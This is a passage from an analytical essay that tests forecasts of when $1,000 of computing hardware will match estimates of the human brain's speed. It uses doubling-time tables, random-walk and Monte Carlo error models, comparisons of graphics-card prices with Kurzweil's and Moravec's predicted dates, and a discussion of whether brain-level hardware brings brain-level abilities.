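In 2023, AMD launched the RX 7600, a graphics card with a peak of about 21.5 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s, for about $270. That is 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000, not counting the cost of the rest of the computer. The table uses this figure as P0 and applies three doubling times: Kurzweil's one year, the 2.46 years that Epoch AI found for graphics cards, and the 3.7 years in AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017).

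| Target (FLOP/s) | Doublings needed | T = 1 year | T = 2.46 years | T = 3.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec's figure, read as FLOP/s) | 0.3 | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's "probably enough") | 3.6 | 2027 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 8.0 | 2031 | 2043 | 2052 |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range) | 10.3 | 2033 | 2048 | 2061 |

The doubling time hardly matters for the lowest target, because $1,000 already bought most of it in 2023. For the highest target, it moves the date by 28 years. Errors in the target and the doubling time also magnify each other. Raising the target from 10^15 to 10^17 delays the date by less than 7 years in the first column of dates and by almost 25 in the last.

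Carlsmith's mechanistic estimates range from 10^13 to 10^17, a span of 13.3 doublings. Those doublings take 13 years if each takes one year, 29 years if each takes 2.2, and 49 years if each takes 3.7. The low end is three doublings below what $1,000 bought in 2023, so if it is correct, hardware reached parity around 2016 at Epoch's rate.

Starting from the RTX 5080 of 2025 instead of the RX 7600 of 2023 makes every date in the 2.46-year column about three years later. At its list price, the newer card offers less 32-bit speed per $1,000 than the older one did.

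For Kurzweil's benchmark of all human brains, 2 × 10^26, the doubling time affects the date more than any other input. The benchmark is 41 doublings from the 2023 starting point, so adding a month to the doubling time delays the date by almost three and a half years. A $1,000 computer would reach the benchmark in 2064 at one doubling a year, in 2124 at Epoch's rate and in 2175 at the slowest rate.

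### How an error in the doubling time arises

Within a few years, AI Impacts published two rates of decline in hardware prices that lead to very different forecasts. In 2015, Grace asked when the hardware for a brain emulation would cost no more than a worker paid $100 an hour. For Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels of detail, prices had to fall by factors of a thousand, ten million and ten billion. She used the long-run rate of a tenfold fall every four years and got 2027, 2043 and 2055.

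Two years later, AI Impacts found that the best hardware prices were falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. Even at the faster rate, Grace's dates become 2045, 2085 and 2115, with the nearest 18 years later and the furthest 60 years later. At the slower rate, the furthest would be 2175.

The date depends partly on which period is used to measure the rate of improvement. AI Impacts gives a tenfold improvement in about four years for the quarter-century before 2015. Since the 1940s, a tenfold improvement has taken five years when measured in instructions per second and 7.7 years in FLOP/s. If these rates had applied from 2023, $1,000 would buy Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2033, 2035 or 2041, respectively. At the recent rates of 10 to 16 years per tenfold improvement, it would do so between 2047 and 2061.

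Measuring only recent years avoids mixing old machines with new ones but makes the result more sensitive to bad data. AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* explains that points wrong by a factor of a thousand barely change the slope of a trend covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude. Over a few years, computing may improve by only half an order of magnitude, and the same errors would hide that progress completely.

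A mistake about the newest machine can affect the forecast twice, because forecasters use that machine as both the starting point and the last point of the trend. Suppose price-performance doubled every 2.46 years over 15 years, which is 6.1 doublings, and a forecaster overstates the last machine's speed by a factor of two. The forecaster then counts 7.1 doublings and calculates a doubling time T of 2.11 years. Parity with 2 × 10^16 seems to be 7 doublings, or 14.7 years, away, when it is really 8 doublings at 2.46 years each, or 19.6 years. An error in the starting point P0 alone would have moved the date by 2.5 years, but the two effects together move it by 4.9. Switching number formats partway through a series produces the same double error.

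### Progress as a random walk

So far this section has treated T as a fixed number that a forecaster may get wrong. But progress varies from year to year, so even a forecaster who knew the long-run average exactly would miss the date.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tried to measure how large such errors usually are. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

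log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

Shocks in this model are permanent. If a memory shortage keeps prices from falling one year, the forecast for the next year is the usual percentage fall from that higher-than-expected price, not a return to the old trend line. The more common method fits a straight line through past data and treats each departure as temporary, which makes distant forecasts look much more certain.

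Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock and m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. For a forecast h years ahead, the variance of the error (the average of its square) is

K² × (h + h² / m)

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from estimating the drift from a limited past, since a small error in the yearly rate adds up over time. The two terms are equal when h equals m, which means the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that, the error in the drift dominates, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

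With very little data, the model gives no useful answer. Because K also has to be estimated, the expected squared error contains a further factor of (m − 1) / (m − 3), which becomes infinite when m, the number of yearly changes, falls to three. Epoch's series for AI chips covers less than three years. Quarterly figures would add data points but still cover the same short period.

### Back-tests on 53 technologies

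Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they chose a past year, estimated the drift from the five yearly changes before it, and forecast the cost for up to 20 years after it. They repeated this for every possible year and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

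The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what the simple random walk implies. Shocks in real data tend to come in runs, with one good year following another, and adding a correlation between successive shocks made the model fit the errors. The researchers chose the strength of that correlation, 0.63, to match the errors, so the agreement in overall size is not independent confirmation. Direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. The fit across twenty different horizons is better evidence, because adjusting one number could easily have failed to produce it.

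Forecasts for the longest horizons were slightly too optimistic. The bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and there were fewer data beyond that. Using more years of history improved the forecasts, which suggests that rates of progress are fairly stable for most technologies.

The selection of technologies probably makes the results look a little better than a real forecaster's would. Farmer and Lafond looked at the whole record before dropping technologies such as nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting partway through that period would not have known which technologies would stop improving.

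Computer hardware was among the fastest-improving products in the data and also among the most erratic. Transistor costs halved every 1.4 years on average, with yearly shocks of 0.24 in natural-logarithm units, or about 27 percent. DRAM memory costs halved every 1.5 years on average, with yearly shocks of 0.38 in the same units. Across all the technologies, those that improved faster tended to have larger shocks.

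### An error band for one forecast

Take the forecast that $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, starting from 8 × 10^13 in 2023. With Epoch's doubling time of 2.46 years, the central date is 2043. Epoch's data run from 2006 to 2021, so m is 15, and the value of K for transistors can serve for graphics cards. (The relation between speed and shocks across all the technologies gives almost the same value, 0.23.)

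For a horizon of 20 years, the simple formula gives

0.24 × √(20 + 400 / 15) = 1.64

in natural-logarithm units, which is a factor of about five in price-performance. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises it to 2.2, or a factor of nine. A factor of nine is 3.2 doublings, and at 2.46 years each they take nearly eight years.

Working out the probability for each year gives a lopsided band:

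| Probability that $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s | Year |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2034 |
| 16 percent | 2037 |
| 50 percent | 2043 |
| 84 percent | 2054 |
| 95 percent | 2068 |

The middle two-thirds of the probability lies between 2037 and 2054, from six years before the central date to eleven years after it. The late side is longer because slow progress leaves more years for shocks to accumulate. The last row is only a rough indication, because it is 45 years ahead and Farmer and Lafond used 20 years in their main tests.

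A conventional trend line would suggest much more certainty. The statistical interval around Epoch's doubling time of 2.46 years runs from 2.24 to 2.72 years, which puts the date between 2041 and 2045. That interval measures how precisely the data fix the slope of a straight line, and the date range holds only if progress stays on that line for another 20 years.

The random-walk band also assumes that Epoch's trend is the right one. Under that assumption, there is less than a 1 percent chance of reaching the target by 2031, the date implied by doubling every year. Defenders of Kurzweil's curve expect a new kind of hardware to take over, and the model can't determine whether it will. The model describes how a technology's progress tends to vary from its past rate, so a forecaster must first choose which technology's history is relevant.

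Falling costs can be extrapolated with Wright's law, which links them to the total number of units made so far, or with the generalised form of Moore's law, which links them to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from both and found that they usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. If one method gives a parity date that is too early, the other probably does too.

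### Forecasts stated as probabilities

A few forecasters have put ranges on all the inputs and calculated a distribution of dates. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gave a 30 percent chance that "human-level hardware" already existed, a 45 percent chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25 percent chance that it would come later.

These probabilities are for a machine that costs as much as a human worker. At $100 an hour, a computer that runs continuously for three years could cost $2.6 million. AI Impacts used three ranges:

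- a brain performs 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, an estimate based on communication between neurons;
- a dollar bought 0.3 to 30 billion FLOP/s in 2017;
- price-performance grows by 16 to 78 percent a year, which means doubling every 1.2 to 4.7 years.

Combining the extremes gives a date between 14 years before the estimate and 41 years after it. The slowest growth rate produces both ends of that range, because slower growth puts the date when hardware reaches the target further away, whether that date is in the past or the future.

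Multiplying extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their limits at once. When AI Impacts used a probability distribution for each input, the range narrowed to between 14 years earlier and 22 years later. With a much wider set of estimates for the brain, the range was between 31 years earlier and 99 years later. AI Impacts weighted the narrower estimates at 60 percent and the wider ones at 40 percent in its published probabilities, and said it was not confident in the result.

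None of these probabilities applies to a $1,000 computer. Cutting the budget from $2.6 million to $1,000 adds 11.3 doublings, which take 14 years at the fastest of the three growth rates and 53 at the slowest.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, went further and included the software side of the problem. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each unknown, calculates the outcome, and repeats this many times to see how often each outcome occurs. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. In each one, the model drew:

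- the level of biological detail an emulation needs, centred on the cells' electrical behaviour;
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion;
- a future price curve for computing, fitted to a random resample of historical data and levelling off eventually;
- a starting date for serious brain-scanning research within 30 years, followed by about ten years of work to make scanning succeed;
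- the time neuroscientists take to turn a scan into a working model, with a spread of 30 years.

Emulation arrives once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. In the scenarios where it arrived, the median date was 2064, half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and 2.4 percent came before 2040. Hardware was the last to be ready in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

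That median covers only the scenarios in which emulation arrived. In a fifth of the scenarios, computing levelled off before it became cheap enough, so emulation never happened. Counting those failures as infinitely late moves the median to around 2070. With Nordhaus's price data instead, the successful scenarios had an earlier median of 2059, but 51 percent of all scenarios failed, so there is no median date when failures are counted.

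*Computing cost floor soon*, a blog post about an earlier version of the model, called this permanent floor under computing costs implausible, especially because it is so far above the cost of a biological brain. The post also objected that the available budget never grows. That matters less, because a budget growing by 3 percent a year would double only about twice in 50 years.

Sandberg tested the first objection by replacing the levelling-off curve with a plain exponential, which has no floor. The median date moved half a century later, to 2115, and half the dates fell between 2101 and 2129, compared with 2053 to 2080 originally. The original curves had allowed for very fast growth before levelling off, whereas the exponential followed the slower long-run average.

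The choice of curve therefore moved the median by 51 years, almost twice the span of the middle half of the main model's dates. The main model's 90 percent range for the computing power of a dollar in 2100 covered 37 orders of magnitude. Sandberg described his predictions as largely a combination of his own guesses and valued the model mainly because other people could change those guesses and see what happened.

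The model also leaves out some constraints. Sandberg assumed that storage would become adequate long before processing, while more recent work on brain simulation treats memory as a main bottleneck. He calculated how much electricity each emulation would use but did not let it delay the date, even though some scenarios required more than current world production. When hardware is the limit, the model's dates are also much too early for a $1,000 computer, because the first emulation costs between $1 million and $1 billion. At that point, $1,000 would buy between a thousandth and a millionth of the machine needed.

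### Choices that a probability does not cover

Random-walk models cover uneven progress and errors in estimating a trend. Monte Carlo models can add uncertainty about the brain, budgets and research. Both still need a definition of the event before they can calculate its probability, and changing the definition can move the date as far as any of these uncertainties. Here is what some of the choices cost, using the prices and speeds of the RTX 5080 for the first three:

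| Choice | Difference | Shift at T = 1 year | Shift at T = 2.46 years | Shift at T = 3.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card alone, or a machine costing twice as much | 2-fold | 1 year | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| List price, or $2,249.99 in a shop | 2.25-fold | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Sparse 4-bit speed, or ordinary 32-bit speed | 32-fold | 5 years | 12 years | 19 years |
| Budget of $1 million, or $1,000 | 1,000-fold | 10 years | 25 years | 37 years |
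| Enough to do the brain's tasks (10^15), or to emulate its electrical detail (10^22) | 10 million-fold | 23 years | 57 years | 86 years |

How much biological detail an emulation needs is a factual question that experiments could eventually answer, so it makes sense for Sandberg to assign probabilities to the different levels. The budget and the type of price are choices of definition, because no experiment can show whether "a $1,000 computer" should include its power supply. A forecaster who averages over such choices is averaging the dates of different events. If one definition puts parity in 2030 and another in 2060, parity may not occur in 2045, their average, under either definition.

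## Did the predicted dates come true?

The wording of the $1,000 forecasts suggests that they come true only if hardware of the stated speed is on sale for the stated sum in the named year. Applying this rule to consumer graphics cards requires choosing a price and a number format. Using list prices for the card alone and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Kurzweil's forecasts of a human brain by 2019, 2020 and 2023 missed by factors of 250 to 820. Moravec's forecast, for before 2030, is close to coming true. If the rule counts 16-bit matrix arithmetic instead, Kurzweil's forecasts still miss by a factor of more than 100, while Moravec's target was reached in 2019.

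### Kurzweil's date for one brain

AMD's RX 5700 XT, launched in July 2019 at $399, has a peak 32-bit speed of 9.75 trillion FLOP/s, or 24 trillion per $1,000. Kurzweil's target of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second is 820 times that amount. A few smaller cards from 2019 offered about a quarter more speed per dollar, which hardly affects the result.

A defender could object to the 32-bit rule because Kurzweil said that from 2000 onward he was counting the simple operations of a neural network, which matrix units perform. NVIDIA's RTX 2060, launched in January 2019 at $349, had a peak of 51.6 trillion 16-bit matrix operations per second, or 148 trillion per $1,000. Counting these operations cuts the shortfall to 135-fold. That may be too generous, because each connection in a neural network takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If Kurzweil's "calculation" is one connection,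 the card performs half as many per second and the shortfall is 270-fold.

The budget can also change. The 1999 book gives $4,000 in one place, which was worth about $6,000 by 2019. These are the results for both budgets:

| Budget in 2019 | Arithmetic counted | Speed per second | Shortfall from 2 × 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 32-bit | 2.4 × 10^13 | 820-fold |
| $1,000 | 16-bit matrix | 1.5 × 10^14 | 135-fold |
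| $6,000 | 32-bit | 1.5 × 10^14 | 140-fold |
| $6,000 | 16-bit matrix | 8.9 × 10^14 | 23-fold |
| $6,000 | 4-bit matrix, whole numbers | 3.5 × 10^15 | 6-fold |

Even the last row falls short, although it is calculated as if the buyer spent the whole sum on graphics cards. NVIDIA's RTX 3080, released in September 2020, came a little closer. It offered 43 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s per $1,000 at its list price, which is still 470 times too slow.

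The forecast looked cautious for much of the time before its due date. The next table compares the 32-bit speed of graphics cards at list price with the curve Kurzweil published in 2001. The figures are in trillions of operations per second per $1,000, not adjusted for inflation.

| Card | Launch | Card's speed | Kurzweil's curve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD HD 4870 | June 2008 | 4.0 | 0.42 | 10 times ahead |
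| AMD R9 280X | October 2013 | 14 | 14 | Level |
| AMD RX 5700 XT | July 2019 | 24 | 790 | 32 times behind |
| AMD RX 7600 | May 2023 | 80 | 14,600 | 180 times behind |
| NVIDIA RTX 5080 | January 2025 | 56 | 50,000 | 890 times behind |

Buyers who switched from ordinary processors to graphics cards got more computing power for $1,000 than the forecast predicted, as Kurzweil's argument about new kinds of hardware implies they should. In 2010, there was good reason to judge the forecast correct. In 2013, the predicted level passed what $1,000 could buy, and no later switch in hardware has closed the gap.

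Kurzweil's own data also fall short of his forecasts. His latest figure, for a 2023 machine, is 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second per $1,000, given in the talk transcribed as *in the past 85 years, computing power has increased*. His 2001 model gave 2 × 10^16 for 2023, about 150 times as much, and his 2005 book gave 10^16, 77 times as much. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking the book's twentieth anniversary, makes the same comparison and puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude. It identifies the machine as Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip.

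Kurzweil nevertheless writes in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", the merging of human and machine intelligence that he expects around 2045. As evidence, he reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he was writing as in 2005. His 2001 formula required an increase of roughly 200,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, about 20 times the increase he reports. For 2005 itself, the formula gives 49 billion calculations per second per $1,000, already about four times the roughly 12 billion that his figures imply.

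The new book says that price-performance has doubled about every sixteen months over the long run, which makes a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart. In 2001, Kurzweil argued that the line curved upward. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review by a retired programmer, measured the slope of the book's main chart and found a doubling every 18.4 months over 80 years. If price-performance doubles every sixteen months from the 2023 figure, $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second in about 2031 and 2 × 10^16 in about 2033.

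### A lower target

According to the same review, Kurzweil's 2024 book puts the brain at 10^14 calculations per second, a hundredth of his 2005 figure. *Halfway to the Singularity* instead describes 10^16 as his consistent estimate, but it cites pages from the 2005 book. Kurzweil's other statements support the review's figure. In the 2024 book, he recalls telling the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1993 that about 10^14 calculations per second would be needed to begin to emulate human intelligence.

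On his website, Kurzweil writes that the relevant measure is the speed and memory needed to match human performance. He says he derived a figure of about 10^14 for the 2005 book and used a range up to 10^16 "to be conservative". He also cites Moravec's estimate of 10^14. According to the review, he gives another defence in the 2024 book, that if 10^14 is too little, enough computing for a more detailed simulation will follow soon.

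Good scientific reasons support a lower figure. Kurzweil's own method gives at most about 10^14 calculations per second if we use the firing rates Carlsmith considers likely and count each signal as one calculation.

Kurzweil's account of the 2005 forecast is less convincing. In remarks to Forbes that August, reprinted in Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he said that matching the brain would take 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations a second, which he expected to cost $1,000 by around 2020. He noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer was "already at 100 trillion" (10^14). On the lower estimate, that computer had already matched the brain, yet he presented it as an early step towards the target.

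Changing Kurzweil's target to 10^14, his 2024 figure, also changes the predicted date, because his curve reaches 10^14 in 2016. His own series was above that level by 2023, so by his own data the hardware came about six years late. The RTX 2060 passed 10^14 in 2019 in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. His 2020 date therefore looks nearly right for the 2024 target, but he did not make that combined forecast in 1999, 2001 or 2005.

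### Moravec's date

Moravec predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, before 2030. If one FLOP/s counts as one instruction, the RX 7600 offered 80 percent of that speed per $1,000 in 2023, using 32-bit arithmetic. Grace's conversion of Moravec's target gives a lower figure, 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which the RTX 3080 passed in 2020.

Ordinary processors are still far short of the benchmark. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X of 2024 has 16 cores and a list price of $649. If every core ran at 5 billion cycles a second and completed four instructions per cycle, the chip would reach 320,000 MIPS, or about 490,000 per $1,000, which is 200 times too slow. Coyle and Hampton's most recent doubling time for programs that do many tasks at once was 5.9 years. At that rate, processors would take about 45 years to reach the benchmark. The estimate counts an instruction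 that adds 16 pairs of numbers at once as a single instruction, so it understates what processors can do with suitable programs.

The graphics card is the fairer test of Moravec's forecast, because his target comes from image processing, which divides easily among thousands of small units. He also counted the work done by special-purpose chips. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* he rated the chess computer Deep Blue as equal to a general-purpose machine of 3 million MIPS because of its specialised chess chips.

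The $1,000 limit is harder to meet for a complete computer than for a graphics card alone. NVIDIA's RTX 5070, which does about 123 trillion 16-bit matrix operations a second, had a list price of $549 in 2025, leaving $451 for the other parts. At that price, Moravec's forecast came true about five years early. TechRadar later found the same card at $899.99, which leaves only about $100, too little for the rest of the computer. Moravec did not say whether the computer's price had to stay within the limit for the forecast to count.

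Moravec's memory requirement is further off. He specified 100 million megabytes, and an RTX 5080 has 16,000, about 1/6,000 of that. Judged on speed and memory together, the prediction has not come true and has little chance of doing so by 2030 unless disk storage counts as memory.

Moravec expected supercomputers to pass his estimate of the brain's computing power by about 2008. Blue Gene/L equalled that estimate in 2005, with 100 trillion calculations a second, if those calculations are comparable to the units Moravec used.

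### Cheaper than a worker

Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought human-like machines had to cost less than people. In 2015 Grace tested that condition directly, using the price of computing by the hour. She estimated that one FLOP/s cost about 10^-13 dollars an hour, hence:

3 × 10^13 FLOP/s × $10^-13 per hour = $3 per hour

On Moravec's estimate, the hardware for a brain was already far cheaper than most human labour. Grace calculated that in about 2009 it had become cheaper than a person paid $100 an hour. But running a $3-an-hour machine continuously for three years costs about $79,000, so this does not mean that Moravec's $1,000 computer existed.

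Grace concluded that the robot revolution should already have begun if Moravec's estimate, her conversion and the prices were right and hardware mattered much more than software. It hadn't, so at least one of those conditions was false. Her calculation doesn't show which, so a critic of Moravec can blame his estimate of the brain and a defender can blame the software.

Grace estimated that running 10^16 calculations per second, Kurzweil's 2005 figure for the brain, cost $1,000 an hour, and expected the price to fall to $100 in about four years. If a chip that does 10^15 16-bit operations per second now rents for $2 an hour, 10^16 per second costs $20 an hour. By this test, computing at Kurzweil's figure would also be cheaper than the $100-an-hour worker, even though no household can buy that much computing power for $1,000.

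### Insects and mice

In *Singularity missed*, Piekniewski checked the forecast at the bottom of Kurzweil's chart, that a $1,000 computer would match an insect's brain around the start of the century. He accepted the growth of computing power but objected to the chart's labels, which equate computing speeds with animals' brains. In 2024 no $1,000 computer could do what an insect does, so he judged the forecast "off by at least 23 years".

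Piekniewski objects that nobody has shown that brains belong on the chart at all. He notes that its defenders usually reply that the labels may need to move a little along the curve, which he thinks misses the problem. Even if the labels were only in the wrong place, the error would be hard to call small, because the insect milestone is already more than two decades overdue.

Kurzweil's chart is about computing speed, and judged on speed alone, its lower lines were only two or three years late. On his assumptions, matching a housefly's brain takes 2 × 10^10 calculations per second, a speed his formula reaches in 2003. NVIDIA's 8800 GTX graphics card easily passed it in 2006. Matching a mouse's brain takes 2 × 10^13 if a mouse has 0.1 percent of a human's synapses, and the formula reaches that speed in 2014. In 2016, AMD's RX 480 offered 2.9 × 10^13 32-bit FLOP/s per $1,000 at its list price.

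This reply makes the forecast much weaker. If "one insect brain" means only 2 × 10^10 calculations per second, and "one human brain" only 2 × 10^16, the chart can be right about chip prices without predicting anything about machines with the skills of an insect or a person. Anyone who uses the reply to excuse the lack of a machine with an insect's skills cannot also cite the chart as a successful prediction of recent AI.

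Piekniewski's grade also has a weakness, since "an insect's abilities" is no more exact than "an insect's brain". A $1,000 computer can play chess and translate text, which no insect can do, but it cannot forage, land on a flower or find its way home on an insect's energy supply. A fair test would name the tasks, the animal and the body that the computer may control.

### Published scores

In January 2010 Kurzweil reported on 108 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, adds the two groups to get 94.4 percent. In another self-assessment that year, cited in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil gave a figure of 86 percent.

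Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be common in 2009, and he maintained that many or most new semiconductors were of this kind. Rennie called them a niche product and cited a forecast from a 2008 market survey that they would make up about 25 percent of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest by 2015. If the forecast was even roughly right, Kurzweil should have marked this prediction as early rather than correct.

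Their dispute over displays was about wording. Kurzweil had predicted eyeglasses that project images into the wearer's eyes. He counted the prediction as correct because some such glasses existed, and said he had never claimed they would be common. By that standard, a single prototype would fulfil a prediction about everyday life.

Volunteers on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing reasoning and AI, gave much lower scores. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that in 2012 they judged 42 percent of 172 predictions for 2009 to be true and 46 percent false. In 2020 they judged 24 percent of 105 predictions for 2019 to be accurate and 67 percent false. Many of the predictions for 2009 that failed in the 2012 review had come true by 2020, so lateness explains part of the low score.

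These percentages cover predictions about education, medicine and daily life as well as computers, so they don't measure how accurate the hardware forecasts were. They also depend on how the grader divides the text. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009, while the volunteers counted 172 in the same book. Splitting a paragraph into five claims makes it count five times in the score, whether it was right or wrong. Anyone can measure the price of computing without judges by dividing a computer's speed by its price.

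### Stating a forecast that others can grade

A calculation can settle whether a forecast came true only if the forecaster fixed the terms in advance. For Kurzweil's 2019 date, changing both the number format and the budget cut the shortfall from 820-fold to 6-fold, and replacing the target afterwards removed it. A usable forecast should therefore give the target in operations per second instead of as a brain, and specify the number format, the kind of price, the base year of the dollars and the parts the $1,000 must cover. It should also state whether one sale at that price is enough or the price has to last.

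For example, a forecaster could write, "By the end of 2030, a new consumer graphics card will offer at least 10^15 16-bit matrix operations per second per $1,000 at its US list price, in 2025 dollars, without counting sparsity." The RTX 5080 offered 2.25 × 10^14 in January 2025, so the target is 2.2 doublings away. If later research changes the estimate for the brain, the forecaster can publish a second forecast and leave the first unchanged.

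A grade should also record the size of the error. Kurzweil's curve starts at 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000, and reaching 2 × 10^16 by 2019 required 23 doublings. Buyers got 13 under the 32-bit rule. Moravec's target was 17.6 doublings above the 500 MIPS of 1998, and the RTX 5080 had reached 16.8 of those doublings by January 2025, with five years left. Both forecasters correctly expected enormous growth, but a pass or fail grade would hide how much closer Moravec came.

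One of Kurzweil's hardware dates has not arrived yet. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces his 2045 date for the Singularity to a claim that $1,000 will buy about 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s. Reaching that level from his figure for 2023 would take 9.6 doublings. That would happen in about 2036 at his rate of one doubling every sixteen months, or in about 2047 at the rate Epoch AI measured for graphics cards, one doubling every 2.46 years.

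## Does hardware that matches a brain bring the brain's abilities?

On favourable measures, $1,000 worth of graphics card reached the speed Moravec estimated for a human brain in 2019 or 2020, but no computer gained a person's full range of abilities as a result. Moravec had not expected that to happen immediately, but he argued that AI improves as fast as the machines researchers use. If so, hardware that matches a brain should be a sign that human abilities are close.

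### Moravec's case for hardware

Moravec's case starts with the period from 1960 to 1990, when AI programs were stuck at about 1 MIPS. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold in that time, but AI researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. In the 1960s, a computer with a good fraction of a MIPS cost a few million dollars. The price of 1 MIPS fell to $100,000 by the early 1980s, about $10,000 by the middle of the decade, and $1,000 by 1990. After that, researchers' machines got faster, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

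He also listed what programs could do at each speed. This table's last column compares each speed with his estimate of 100 million MIPS for a brain.

| Speed (MIPS) | What programs could do | Fraction of a brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot | 1/100,000,000 |
| 10 | Follow complex grey patches in an image; read most printed text | 1/10,000,000 |
| 50 | Prove a theorem that mathematicians had sought for 60 years | 1/2,000,000 |
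| 100 | Follow a road; learn unusual typefaces from examples | 1/1,000,000 |
| About 115 | Transcribe continuous speech by any English speaker | 1/870,000 |
| 1,000 | Sense the rough three-dimensional layout of a place (expected) | 1/100,000 |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter (expected) | 1/10,000 |
| 3 million, for chess only | Beat the world chess champion | 1/30 |

The 10,000 MIPS entry is extrapolated from programs that took about an hour to find objects on a 10 MIPS machine. At a thousand times that speed, they would take about 3.6 seconds.

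Faster computers also changed how people wrote software. At 10 MIPS, programmers wrote the rules for recognising parts of letters by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn typefaces from examples. The speech program Sphinx II, which ran in 1992 on a 15 MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry, had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. This is the best part of Moravec's case, because it means faster hardware can replace some of the understanding that programmers would otherwise need.

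Chess is a rough comparison. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines, so chess programs kept getting faster hardware while the rest of AI did not. Over forty years, the number of move sequences the programs could examine grew ten-million-fold, and their play improved from very poor to world-champion level.

Recent AI also fits the argument. According to the scaling hypothesis, neural networks improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that AI's improvement since 2020 has come from computing power, supplied by giant data centres.

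### What the history leaves open

Moravec credited the progress in chess to faster computers, but also to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions. Speech recognition needed the volunteers' recordings as well as fast processors. Because ideas, data and speed all improved over the same decades, we can't tell from his history how much each contributed.

Programs on the same machine could also differ greatly. In Moravec's account, the first full chess program and an early checkers program both ran on an IBM 704. The chess program played atrociously, while the checkers program, which learned how to score positions, beat the champion of Connecticut. Checkers is an easier game, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software, but it shows that a machine's speed doesn't determine how well it plays.

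The theorem prover in the table, EQP, is harder to reconcile with the view that hardware must match a brain before it can have the brain's abilities. EQP ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, or about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions. By Moravec's estimate, a brain does that much computation in a second and a half.

Moravec explained such cases by saying that people use their brains inefficiently on tasks that did not matter for survival. He suggested that the chess champion Garry Kasparov used his brain at 1/30 efficiency when playing chess. That is the ratio needed to reconcile Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS with 100 million for a brain, and he did not measure it independently. An efficiency of 1/1,000 would fit a brain of 3 billion MIPS.

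For arithmetic, his figures imply an efficiency of less than 1 in 10^14. If efficiency varies this much, the speed of a whole brain is a poor guide to when computers will match people at a particular task.

### Allen's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil's dates in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article for MIT Technology Review. They argued that running existing software faster would not be enough. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes Allen as saying that creating smarter software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". He thought researchers had only begun to gain that understanding.

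According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), Allen thought researchers were unlikely to get the necessary software by 2045, whether by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. He and Greaves blamed a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to make further progress.

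They argue that duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem. In a comparison quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they say a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also needs to know how the parts work together.

About a week later, in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. He compared the growth of computing with the behaviour of a gas, which is predictable even though the path of each particle is not. The comparison defends his forecast of hardware prices, but it doesn't explain where the software would come from.

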